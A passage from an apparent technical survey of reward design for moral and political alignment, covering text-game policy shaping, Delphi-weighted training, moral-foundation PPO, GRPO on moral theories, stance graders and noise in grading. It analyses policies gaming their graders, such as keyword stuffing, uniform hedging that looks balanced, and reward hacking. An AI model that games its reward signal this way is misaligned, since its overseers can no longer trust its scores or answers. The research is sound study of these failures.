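Here *c* is the situation, *a* is the command and *f*(*a*) is the classifier's score for how immoral the command is. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 10, the agent almost never chooses a flagged command. This method is called *policy shaping*.

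The classifier was an encoder fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios with human moral labels. The program turned each command into a sentence such as "I kill lizard." and passed it to the encoder without the surrounding story. The command "take watch" therefore gets the same score whether the watch belongs to the player or to a murdered man.

The more familiar method, *reward shaping*, changes the reward instead. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each flagged action, so the agent had to learn from experience that such actions bring less reward. They also ran both methods with an *oracle*, which replaces the classifier with the human annotations and is always right by the test's standard. In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of harmful acts towards others in one episode.

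| Method | Source of the moral judgement | Immorality | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | None | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Reward shaping | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Reward shaping | Annotations | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Policy shaping | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Policy shaping | Annotations | 0.13 | 3.5% |

Policy shaping with the classifier reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (One sentence in the paper gives 64%, which its own tables contradict.) Using the annotations instead reduced immorality by 96%, so the classifier achieved only about two-fifths of the possible improvement, and about half with reward shaping. This is roughly as expected from a classifier that was right on 63.4% of a hard set of yes-or-no moral questions.

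The effect also varied widely between games. Two of the 25, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction, and in three others the agent behaved worse with the classifier than without it. All the agents earned less than 4% of the available points on average, so they never reached most of the moral choices in the games.

The results seem to favour policy shaping, but the two methods used penalties of very different sizes. With reward shaping's deduction of 0.5, crushing the lizard still earns 2.5 points, whereas policy shaping's deduction of 10 rules it out. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that reward shaping has the advantage of being able to take an action's consequences into account, and some actions are wrong only because of their consequences.

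Two variations show how much the form of the score matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues multiplied γ by the classifier's raw probability instead of using a threshold, immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and the share of points fell to 3.1%. With γ at 10, a difference of 0.1 between two scores changes the Q-value by 1, so small errors affected many choices. They also tried a classifier trained to predict how pleasant a scenario is. Its overall result was similar, at 2.44, but it was better at preventing the gravest acts, such as killing, whose average fell to 0.040 from 0.054 with the commonsense classifier.

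A veto doesn't block harmful commands that the classifier misses (its false negatives), so the agent learns to choose the ones that earn points. But GPT-2's proposals stay fixed while the agent learns, so the agent can't discover new wordings that the classifier would miss. A chatbot in training can, because it writes its own text.

### Social norms before training

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, moved the moral judgement to an earlier stage. They used Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model that had learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Running a model of that size at every step of a game would have taken too much computing power. Instead, Delphi rated the examples from which GPT-2 learned to propose commands, and its ratings set how much each example counted:

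$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad}\mid c,a)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$$

𝓛_seq is the ordinary loss for predicting the command that a player typed, and λ is a constant. A command that Delphi rates 90% likely to be bad has a tenth of the influence of one it rates 0% likely to be bad. Delphi's input includes both the situation and the command. After GPT-2 is trained on the weighted examples, the agent trains on the game's points alone.

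Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored seriousness and included harm to the player, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

| Method | Harmfulness | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judgement | 2.35 | 3.5% |
| Policy shaping with the ETHICS classifier | 1.48 | 3.4% |
| The same, with the new training examples | 2.16 | 3.6% |
| Examples weighted by Delphi | 1.26 | 3.8% |
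| Delphi weighting plus reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.5% |
| Delphi weighting plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.5% |
| Delphi weighting plus annotations | 0.45 | 3.5% |

The 25% reduction in harmful behaviour reported in the abstract is a reduction in harm per unit of progress. Harm itself fell by 15% compared with the earlier method. But the new examples, which came from games played by perfect agents, made the earlier method more harmful, so it is fairer to compare results on the same examples. In that comparison, Delphi's weighting reduced harm by 42%.

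Adding a moral penalty during reinforcement learning made the agent slightly worse. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that an agent with two competing aims learns from a noisier signal. They used a smaller version of Delphi for these penalties, though, so less accurate judgements may be part of the explanation. Another advantage of weighting the examples is that the agent gains nothing from producing text that Delphi misjudges, because Delphi never scores the agent during reinforcement learning. Delphi's systematic errors still reach the agent through the examples, just as the toxicity classifier's errors did in the filtering experiments by Welbl and colleagues.

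The human annotations are an imperfect standard too. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 annotated moments and the 15 turns before each one. The workers agreed with the annotation on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time and matched the full label 24% of the time. The annotators had labelled each event regardless of context, so breaking into a house always counted as bad. Part of the gap between the classifier and the "oracle" may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about the labels.

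### Five classifiers, five chatbots

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM used classifiers to reward a chatbot's whole answers, whereas the classifier in the games scored commands of a few words. They wanted a system that adapts to each user's moral profile and built it in three stages.

1. They trained a classifier for each of the five moral foundations on Social Chemistry, a dataset of human judgements about everyday actions. A negative judgement became a 0, and a neutral or positive one became a 1.
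2. They made five copies of OpenAssistant, a 12-billion-parameter chatbot, and trained each with PPO. Each copy's only reward was one classifier's probability that its answer belonged to class 1.
3. They trained another model to merge the five copies' answers to a question according to the user's profile.

They then scored each copy on 5,000 new questions. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed.

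| Foundation | Before training | After training | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% | 93% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% | 87% |
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% | 86% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% | 68% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% | 49% |

These figures come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards, so the table can't show whether the copy became more loyal or learned to give answers that the loyalty classifier overrates. Using new questions doesn't resolve this, because an over-optimized policy scores better on new prompts too. A second classifier that took no part in training could have helped to distinguish the two possibilities.

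Merging neutral with positive judgements causes a different problem, which would remain even if the classifiers made no mistakes. Suppose a perfect loyalty classifier scores 1,000 answers. The invented counts below show two ways to get the reported scores.

| | Before training | After: more loyalty | After: more neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds loyalty | 200 | 438 | 200 |
| Neutral | 544 | 544 | 782 |
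| Violates loyalty | 256 | 18 | 18 |
| Score | 74.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

In the last column, the copy has learned only to avoid disloyalty. It could get the full reward by telling the exhausted daughter that every family is different and that there is a lot to consider. Avoiding disloyalty is also easier to learn, because many questions have nothing to do with loyalty and almost any question can be given a bland answer. The high starting scores fit this reading, since a score that neutral text passes should start high. But they don't prove it, because OpenAssistant had already been trained on human preferences and its answers may simply have been polite.

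Neutral answers would defeat the purpose of this system, though they might satisfy a developer who only wants a chatbot to avoid encouraging betrayal. If all five copies drift towards the same inoffensive answer, the final model has no moral differences to weigh against a user's profile. Dognin and colleagues report each copy's score only for its own foundation, so their results don't show whether the loyalty copy differs from the others or became less caring.

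Dognin and colleagues mention that a KL penalty can be added to prevent exploitation, but they don't say whether they used one or how strong it was. Tennant and colleagues used the same training library and kept its default KL control, so the IBM copies may have had it too. Dognin and colleagues also report no human evaluation of the five copies, which would have been the most direct way to find out what the copies had learned.

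Their test of the complete system provides little evidence about this. It used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still give the opposite advice. The IBM system had the highest ROUGE scores, but it had been trained to reproduce reference answers from the same dataset, while its competitors had at most a few examples in a prompt. When Dognin and colleagues instead prompted a Llama model to merge the five copies' answers, the merged answers scored lower than those of every other system they tested, including the same Llama model without the copies' help.

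### Rewards for reasoning under a moral theory

Several newer systems reward a model for reasoning according to a moral theory such as utilitarianism. The grader has to judge whether a decision or argument fits the theory, which is harder than detecting a value in a text.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used answers fixed in advance instead of a learned grader. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose between two actions in each of 680 dilemmas, using utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning in turn. A 4-billion-parameter model then trained with GRPO on one theory at a time, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. It got +3 for the action Claude had chosen for that theory, −1 for the other action and −3 if its decision was unclear. It also got 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2.

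An and Du argue that the cap prevents superficial learning, because a wrong decision with every keyword earns +1, less than the +3 for a right decision with none. Their argument holds when replies differ in their decisions. But GRPO compares replies to the same dilemma, in groups of four here, and once all four choose the right action, the +3 cancels out. Any remaining differences in reward come from keywords alone, and standard GRPO scales them up to the same size as differences in decisions. As training succeeds, a larger share of its signal therefore comes from vocabulary.

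An and Du tested the models on 50 other dilemmas, using prompts that didn't mention any theory. The scores measure a model's agreement with each of the three theories, scaled to add up to 1, so they aren't percentages of decisions. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score started at 0.586 and never improved. An and Du chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the results, especially the duty-based one, which peaked halfway through training and then declined. The test covers only decisions, so it can't show whether the models' reasoning improved or they only used more keywords. Claude supplied the labels, so a perfect utilitarian score would mean agreement with Claude's idea of a utilitarian.

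*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) used learned graders. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of written justifications for answers to ETHICS questions, and its choices were used to train a small reward model for each of five moral theories. In a second version, a general-purpose language model scored the answers directly. The policy, Flan-T5-XL, was trained first on labelled examples and then with PPO. The table gives its accuracy against the human labels.

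| Theory | Original model | After labelled examples | PPO, reward model | PPO, direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Duty | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning erased most of what the model had learned from the labelled examples. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues call this reward hacking. They found that the graders scored even well-reasoned answers below 0.3, and suggest that the policy returned to generic answers because those scored higher. The 96.9% figure is inflated because an answer's position in the utilitarian data reveals its label.

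Their own comparisons mostly contradict this explanation. A policy that exploits a reward model should score higher on it than it did before training, but when these reward models scored the answers, the PPO-trained policies won only 15% to 49% of comparisons against their earlier versions. The result closest to exploitation is for virtue ethics, where the policy's accuracy fell by 22 points but it still won 49% of comparisons. In the other cases, PPO seems not to have raised the reward at all.

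The reward models also had a more basic fault. Their test always paired a justification by Gemini, labelled as better, with one by Llama 2. The reward model for justice preferred Llama 2's justification in 94% of pairs, and the one for virtue ethics did so in 71%. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues still counted these choices as correct because Llama 2's justifications were more detailed. But the reward models may have learned to recognise detail, or one model's style, and learned little about justice.

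Experts can also write the criteria, as they did for MoReBench, a benchmark with rubrics for moral reasoning. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes rewards based on it. One item in a rubric for the exhausted daughter's question might be whether the reasoning considers what her mother wants. Such rubrics give the policy credit for separate steps of an argument and are easy to inspect, but a grader still has to decide whether the text meets each item.

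In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind had a model grade its own moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each one. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments per dilemma under one of five assigned moral theories. It then compared every pair of arguments for quality, in both orders, and the winners earned more reward. On arguments written by people, the model agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a consistent answer, but nobody checked its judgements of its own arguments.

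The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other stylistic feature that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured, and the model used them much more after training. The model also became more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. Its moral judgement did not improve. In everyday conflicts, it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% of cases, against 45.3%). It accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

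The judge and the policy were the same model, so training changed both. After training, the judge failed to give a consistent answer on 47.3% of the human-written pairs, up from 33.5%. Training treated such pairs as ties, so if the judge was equally inconsistent about the model's own arguments, the reward distinguished between fewer of them as training went on.

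## Stance and political-leaning graders

Moral classifiers usually reward a policy for expressing more of a value. Few developers want a chatbot to be as liberal or as conservative as possible, so graders for stance or political leaning usually reward it for staying near a midpoint or matching the balance of the articles it is summarising. The reward is highest at that point on the scale and falls on either side.

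Rewarding scores near the midpoint makes some classifier errors more harmful. Suppose a classifier scores texts from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), but every score is 0.1 too high. If the reward were the score itself, the error would have no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. If the reward is −|score − 0.5|, the text with the highest reward has a true position of 0.4, so the policy learns a liberal lean that the classifier scores as perfectly balanced. Scores near 0.5 are also ambiguous, because the text may weigh both sides fairly, have nothing to do with politics, or be something the classifier can't classify.

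### Rewarding a classifier's doubt

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce political bias in GPT-2's continuations of prompts such as "I want to talk about marijuana, because". They adjusted the model's output during generation, using one of two rewards and a KL constraint, instead of retraining it from scratch.

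The first reward used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. Liu and colleagues picked a set of 250 words typical of liberal news and another of 250 typical of conservative news. The reward was higher when a newly generated word was far from both sets and equally far from each.

The second reward used a classifier that estimates *p*, the probability that the text so far is conservative. For each word, the reward was

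$$r = -\log \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

averaged over the most recent words. It is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.11 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and close to zero when the classifier is certain. GPT-2 therefore earned most for text that left the classifier unsure.

The classifier was trained on about 120,000 articles from ten US news outlets. Each article was labelled with its outlet's ideology, so every CNN article counted as liberal, whatever its subject. The classifier may therefore give an uncertain result for a balanced text, but it might do the same for gardening advice or a garbled sentence.

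Liu and colleagues measured the results with a second classifier that had a different design but learned from the same articles and labels, so it would share any errors in them. Their main measure, *indirect bias*, compares the classifier's scores for a subset of one type of prompt, such as prompts with men's names, with its scores for all prompts of that type. A model that wrote equally liberal text about everybody would have an indirect bias of zero.

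| Method | Indirect bias | Perplexity | Bias rated by people (1 to 7) | Readability rated by people (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.31 | 28.7 | 4.72 | 4.33 |
| Word-embedding reward | 0.63 | 63.7 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| Classifier reward | 0.34 | 62.5 | 4.25 | 4.93 |

The classifier reward cut measured bias by 74%, but the 170 people who rated the texts saw a drop of only about half a point on a seven-point scale. They rated the word-embedding texts as slightly less biased than the classifier-guided ones, although the word-embedding texts had nearly twice as much measured bias. The comparison is rough, because indirect bias is a property of thousands of texts taken together and each person read eight paragraphs. Still, the classifiers' figures probably overstate the reduction a reader would notice.

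People found the new text more readable, even though its perplexity had doubled. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with small language models trained on GPT-2's original output, so any change in style would raise it.

### Matching a set of articles

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, used a source text as the target. They had noticed that summarisers exaggerate the majority view. If most reviews of a product are positive, for example, the summary tends to leave out the complaints. Their political task was to summarise three US news articles about the same event, written from different political positions. Part of the reward was

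$$R_P = -\,\big|\text{polarity(summary)} - \text{polarity(articles)}\big|$$

Lei and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on labelled articles from the news site AllSides, and defined polarity as the probability it assigns to "conservative". The source's polarity is the average over the three articles. Two further rewards favoured keeping the articles' content and writing fluently.

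This reward depends on a difference between scores, so an error that shifts every score by the same amount cancels out. Errors that differ between summaries and articles still affect the reward, and they are a real possibility because the classifier learned from articles, which are much longer than summaries.

The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the summary's polarity and the articles' polarity. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with an expert's summary.

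| Summaries | Polarity gap (RMSE) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.263 | 42.4 |
| Lei and colleagues' model before reinforcement learning | 0.216 | 43.8 |
| The same model afterwards | 0.183 | 43.7 |
| Written by experts | 0.198 | – |

The gap shrank by 15% with almost no loss of shared words. But the same classifier measured the gap and supplied the reward, and Lei and colleagues describe no second one. By this measure, the trained model is more balanced than the experts. It may be fairer than they are, or it may have learned what the classifier responds to, which the experts had no reason to do. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations, but Lei and colleagues collected them only for product reviews. Four specialists in language processing rated the trained model's summaries of those reviews as closer to the reviews' balance (a distance of 0.35, against 0.45 before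 training).

On the product reviews, using polarity as the only reward cut the gap from 0.215 to 0.155, compared with 0.182 for all three rewards. This brought the model closest to the right balance, but its output lost some of the content, and ROUGE-1 dropped from 29.2 to 25.2.

A matching reward also passes on the slant of the sources. If all three articles lean right, the highest-scoring summary does too. This is reasonable for a summariser, but a chatbot answering a question often has no source to match.

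### Political Consistency Training

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed system of this kind. It targets *covert* political bias, which appears only when one compares how a model treats opposing subjects, because each reply might be defensible alone. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write the same kind of attack on Islam.

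They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 1,000 prompts about subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every reply, using one of two schemes:

- **Helpfulness prompts (500).** These ask for one side, as in "Tell me how bad strict abortion bans are for women's health". The judge scores the reply from 0 to 5, with low scores for refusing, hedging or arguing the opposite case.
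- **Sentiment prompts (500).** These are open, as in "Tell me about gun control". The judge sees the reply next to two *anchors*, a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same prompt. It gives a bias score from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right one), and a separate helpfulness score from 0 to 2.

The reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$r(y\mid x)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h(y)) & \text{for helpfulness prompts}\\[2pt] r_{\text{bias}}(b(y))\cdot r_{\text{aux}}(h_{\text{aux}}(y)) & \text{for sentiment prompts}\end{cases}$$

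Here *h*, *b* and *h*_aux are the judge's scores. The function *r*_help rises from −4 for a broken reply to 2 for an excellent one. *r*_bias maps a bias score of 3 to 4, scores of 2 and 4 to 2, and scores at either end of the scale to 1. *r*_aux maps helpfulness scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 3.

For the test, Phan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked for praise and criticism of each in several wordings, which made 1,000 pairs of replies. Judges scored each pair for differences in rhetoric (*sentiment consistency*) and each reply for how fully it did what the user asked (*helpfulness consistency*). The second score measures helpfulness more than consistency, despite its name. GPT-5.5 was the main judge, so that the judge used in training was not the only one grading the model. Three other models repeated the scoring.

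| Judge | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% → 61.5% | 51.6% → 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% → 59.8% | 53.8% → 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (also the training judge) | 17.4% → 56.6% | 45.5% → 95.9% |

Under every judge, the trained model averaged higher on the two scores than the much larger commercial models in the comparison. Its gains were about as large under GPT-5.5 and Claude as under Gemini, which suggests that it did not mainly learn Gemini's quirks. Sentiment improved less under DeepSeek, by 25 points compared with 37 to 41 under the other judges.

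All four judges used the same instructions and the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, which the training judge also had. Adding a second judge can reveal one judge's quirks, but a flaw in the shared instructions would affect every row. Anthropic's public test of political even-handedness is more independent because its prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. The model's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%.

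Considerable bias remains. A sentiment score of 61.5% implies that GPT-5.5 still detected some asymmetry in more than a third of the pairs.

### Hedging and uncritical agreement

Phan and colleagues use two measures because a model can raise either one by a shortcut. One such shortcut is uniform hedging. Suppose the exhausted daughter asks about a proposal to pay people who care for relatives. A model that replies "this is a complex issue on which people disagree", and is equally cautious about every other policy, looks perfectly consistent but gives her no information.

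The second shortcut, uncritical agreement, is the reverse of the first. The model argues without qualification for whatever position the prompt requests, so it scores well on helpfulness. But it may still use loaded language and selective facts for one side and a measured tone for the other.

Hedging is the more obvious danger for any midpoint reward, because a text with no position can't be far from the middle. Models also already hedge, so training only has to make them do it more often. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured hedging in *IssueBench*, a set of 2.49 million writing requests on 212 political issues. GPT-4o mini mentioned the other side in most of its replies on 77 of the issues when asked to write positively, and on 86 when asked to write negatively.

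Multiplying the two scores is meant to prevent this. The table shows the reward for five possible answers about paying family carers, along with a simple sum of the scores, which Phan and colleagues did not use.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
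| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced, with almost no content | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both rules give the highest reward to the same answer, but they reward the policy differently for partial improvements. If the scores are added, moving from strongly slanted to balanced always earns 3 points, even for an answer with almost no content. If they are multiplied, the same move earns 9 points for an answer with a real conclusion, 3 for one with an empty conclusion and none for one with almost no content.

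The product does less to discourage milder hedging. A balanced answer with an empty conclusion still earns 4, while a strongly slanted answer with a real conclusion earns 3. If a model's attempts at a prompt were all of these two kinds, GRPO would favour the hedged answer. The protection against hedging also depends on a second judgement by Gemini, which has to distinguish a real conclusion from a sentence that only sounds like one.

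Uncritical agreement has no such barrier within a single reward. One-sided prompts reward compliance, though an answer needs a measured tone and some awareness of opposing arguments for the top score. The pressure towards balance comes from the open prompts, so the model has to carry that habit over to one-sided requests. The higher sentiment scores suggest that it does, because every prompt in the main test asks for praise or criticism. But for the same reason, the test doesn't show whether the model hedges on open questions, where balance was rewarded.

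Phan and colleagues state that either reward alone would push the model into one of the shortcuts. They report no training run that tests this or that replaces the product with a sum. Their closest evidence comes from prompting. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, fits the description of uniform hedging well, scoring 48.6% for sentiment consistency and 24.4% for helpfulness. These results show that a cautious model can look balanced. The product-review experiment by Lei and colleagues is better evidence about training because a model rewarded only for polarity lost content, but it involved a different task and a much smaller model.

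### What stance detectors get wrong

A grader that rewards texts near the midpoint of a scale has to place them accurately on it, but stance detectors have known faults. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* that language models tend to mistake tone for stance and to favour certain people and topics. More biased models were worse at detecting stance.

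Either fault could change which text the grader rates as balanced. If the grader scores negative tone as opposition, a policy can make a one-sided argument for a proposal score as balanced by adding gloomy adjectives. If it scores text about one politician as more favourable than equivalent text about her rival, the text it rates as balanced will be more critical of her than of her rival.

Researchers have tested some stance detectors on text written by language models, which is an advantage over the value classifiers described earlier. For *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues labelled 500 model replies on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth label for refusals. They then tested 13 language models as classifiers. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.77 and almost never confused support with opposition. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly" on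 the same side, and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88.

This accuracy is good enough for a survey of which side models take, but less reassuring for a grader. A reward for balance depends on small differences, such as whether a text mentions the other side at all, which separates "mostly pro" from "only pro". It depends on them even more once training has removed the openly partisan replies.

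Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) had more trouble with the stance classifier for *Only a Little to the Left*, a study of political bias in 11 language models. An existing classifier performed poorly on the models' answers, so they fine-tuned it on 1,320 labelled answers. It then reached a macro F1 of 0.93, but only on answers where its confidence was at least 0.9. They discarded the other third. Their two human annotators also disagreed on some answers (kappa 0.68).

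Discarding doubtful cases is sensible in a survey, but a grader has to give every reply some reward. Giving uncertain cases zero reward would teach the policy to write in whatever way makes the classifier confident. The classifier reward for GPT-2 had the opposite effect, because it was highest for the texts that Faulborn and colleagues would have discarded as unreliable.

### Political leanings in ordinary reward models

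A reward can have a political leaning even if nobody designed it to measure politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models trained on human preferences. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. On average, all three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher.

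They then tested whether reward models trained only to prefer true statements would also favor left-leaning ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, about subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

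The leaning varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored especially high on climate, energy and labour unions, but both groups of reward models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation. A developer therefore can't correct the leaning by adding a constant to the score of every right-leaning text.

Political preference is only one of several possible explanations for the result. GPT-3.5 may have written the two sides differently. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen, while the right-leaning one says that their rights "undermine traditional values". A reward model that gives higher scores to mild language would score the first statement higher. Fulay and colleagues tested for stylistic cues by training a simple model on short word sequences. These cues could explain the leaning on the facts generated by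 language models, but not on the other three datasets. The test would detect words typical of one side but could miss a difference in tone.

They also acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that their idea of politics is mostly American. On topics such as climate change, a left-leaning statement may also be closer to the scientific evidence, in which case a truthfulness reward should score it higher. This explanation works less well for labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values.

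Later studies are consistent with the finding but don't confirm its cause. Röttger and colleagues compared models' default stances with US voters' opinions on 20 issues and found the models closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17. They cite the truthfulness result as one possible explanation but say their data can't identify the cause. Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were generally further left than models without that training. This suggests that some of the leaning enters late in training, though their measurements also changed with the wording of the prompts. Both studies tested language models' answers rather than the reward models used to train them.

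The shape of the stance reward determines how much such a leaning affects a policy that also has a stance grader. Let *s* be the policy's position on the 0-to-1 scale, and suppose an ordinary reward model adds *k* points per unit of movement to the left. If the stance reward is −|*s* − 0.5|, the best position stays at 0.5 as long as *k* is below 1. If the stance reward is −(*s* − 0.5)², the best position moves left by *k*/2, even when *k* is small. A sharply peaked reward is therefore better at keeping a small leaning from moving the policy, but it also holds the policy more firmly in the wrong place if the grader's midpoint is off.

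### Where the midpoint comes from

In Political Consistency Training, the midpoint depends on two anchor texts, both written by Gemini. Its instructions for each were to act as a secret activist who appears neutral, makes no false claims and avoids extremes. The instructions differed only in the words "left" and "right", but one text may still lean more strongly than the other. Suppose that on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the left anchor is at −6 and the right one only at +2, because Gemini writes conservative arguments more mildly. The midpoint is then −2, and the reward trains the policy to lean left.

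Phan and colleagues recognise that the trained model would inherit such an asymmetry, and they audited anchors from four models before choosing Gemini. A language model judged whether either anchor argued for the wrong side and how clearly the two differed. Gemini's anchors were distinct enough to use for 97.6% of topics, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5, which often wrote two nearly identical texts. They didn't check whether the anchors were equally far from the centre. A pair at −6 and +2 would pass, since the texts differ clearly and each leans the right way. Phan and colleagues suggest that having people write and label the anchors would be an improvement. This would at least let conservatives and liberals judge whether the anchors represent them equally well.

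Even with symmetrical anchors, the middle might not be neutral. Each system in this section defines neutrality differently. For GPT-2, it was the point at which a classifier can't tell one group of American news outlets from another, and for the summaries, it was the average of three articles. Faulborn and colleagues count a model as unbiased if it agrees equally often with left-wing and right-wing statements, so a model that agrees with everything gets a bias score of zero, as does one that never takes a position.

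Another difficulty with comparing paired subjects is that somebody has to decide what counts as a pair. The test by Phan and colleagues pairs "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism" and asks the model to argue that each is good. Most people would want a chatbot to respond differently to those two requests, but the judge may count the difference as bias. The pairs also come from American and Western politics, so a model that is balanced on them may seem partisan in a country with different parties and disputes.

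The judge's instructions list false balance (giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one) as a form of bias. Phan and colleagues argue that their method therefore affects only contested questions, but they don't report testing this on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side.

Training also moved the model's own policy preferences towards the centre. Phan and colleagues had it choose between pairs of policy proposals and placed the results on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. The position of zero depends on which politicians the researchers included and on a language model's simulation of their preferences, so a score of zero isn't neutral in any deeper sense.

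Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people could accept. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending a policy. In their version, language models play the citizens, so the target would still depend on how accurately the models represent people who disagree with one another.

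## How grading errors change the policy

A grader's error rate poorly predicts how much its errors will harm training. It matters more whether the errors depend on features of a reply that the policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it is unrelated to the prompt and the reply once the true label is fixed, and systematic if it depends on them. Nearly all the evidence on how the effects of these two kinds of error differ comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check every answer and count a grader's mistakes throughout training.

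### Errors unrelated to the text

Take a grader that gives each reply a yes (1) or a no (0). The true label *z* is 1 if the reply upholds the value and 0 if it doesn't. The grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of the replies with *z* = 0 and wrongly rejects a share *b* of those with *z* = 1, whatever the replies say. A good reply then earns 1 − *b* on average and a bad one earns *a*. One formula covers both cases:

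$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid z] = a + (1-a-b)\,z$$

Every reply's reward includes the first *a*, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The true label remains, multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index, or *J*. If the grader accepts 10% of bad replies and rejects 20% of good ones, *J* is 0.7, so the average reward gap between good and bad replies shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Good replies still receive more reward on average, so training goes in the right direction but more slowly. When *a* + *b* reaches 1, the gap disappears, and above 1, bad replies receive more reward on average than good ones.

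Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the share *p* of bad replies to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

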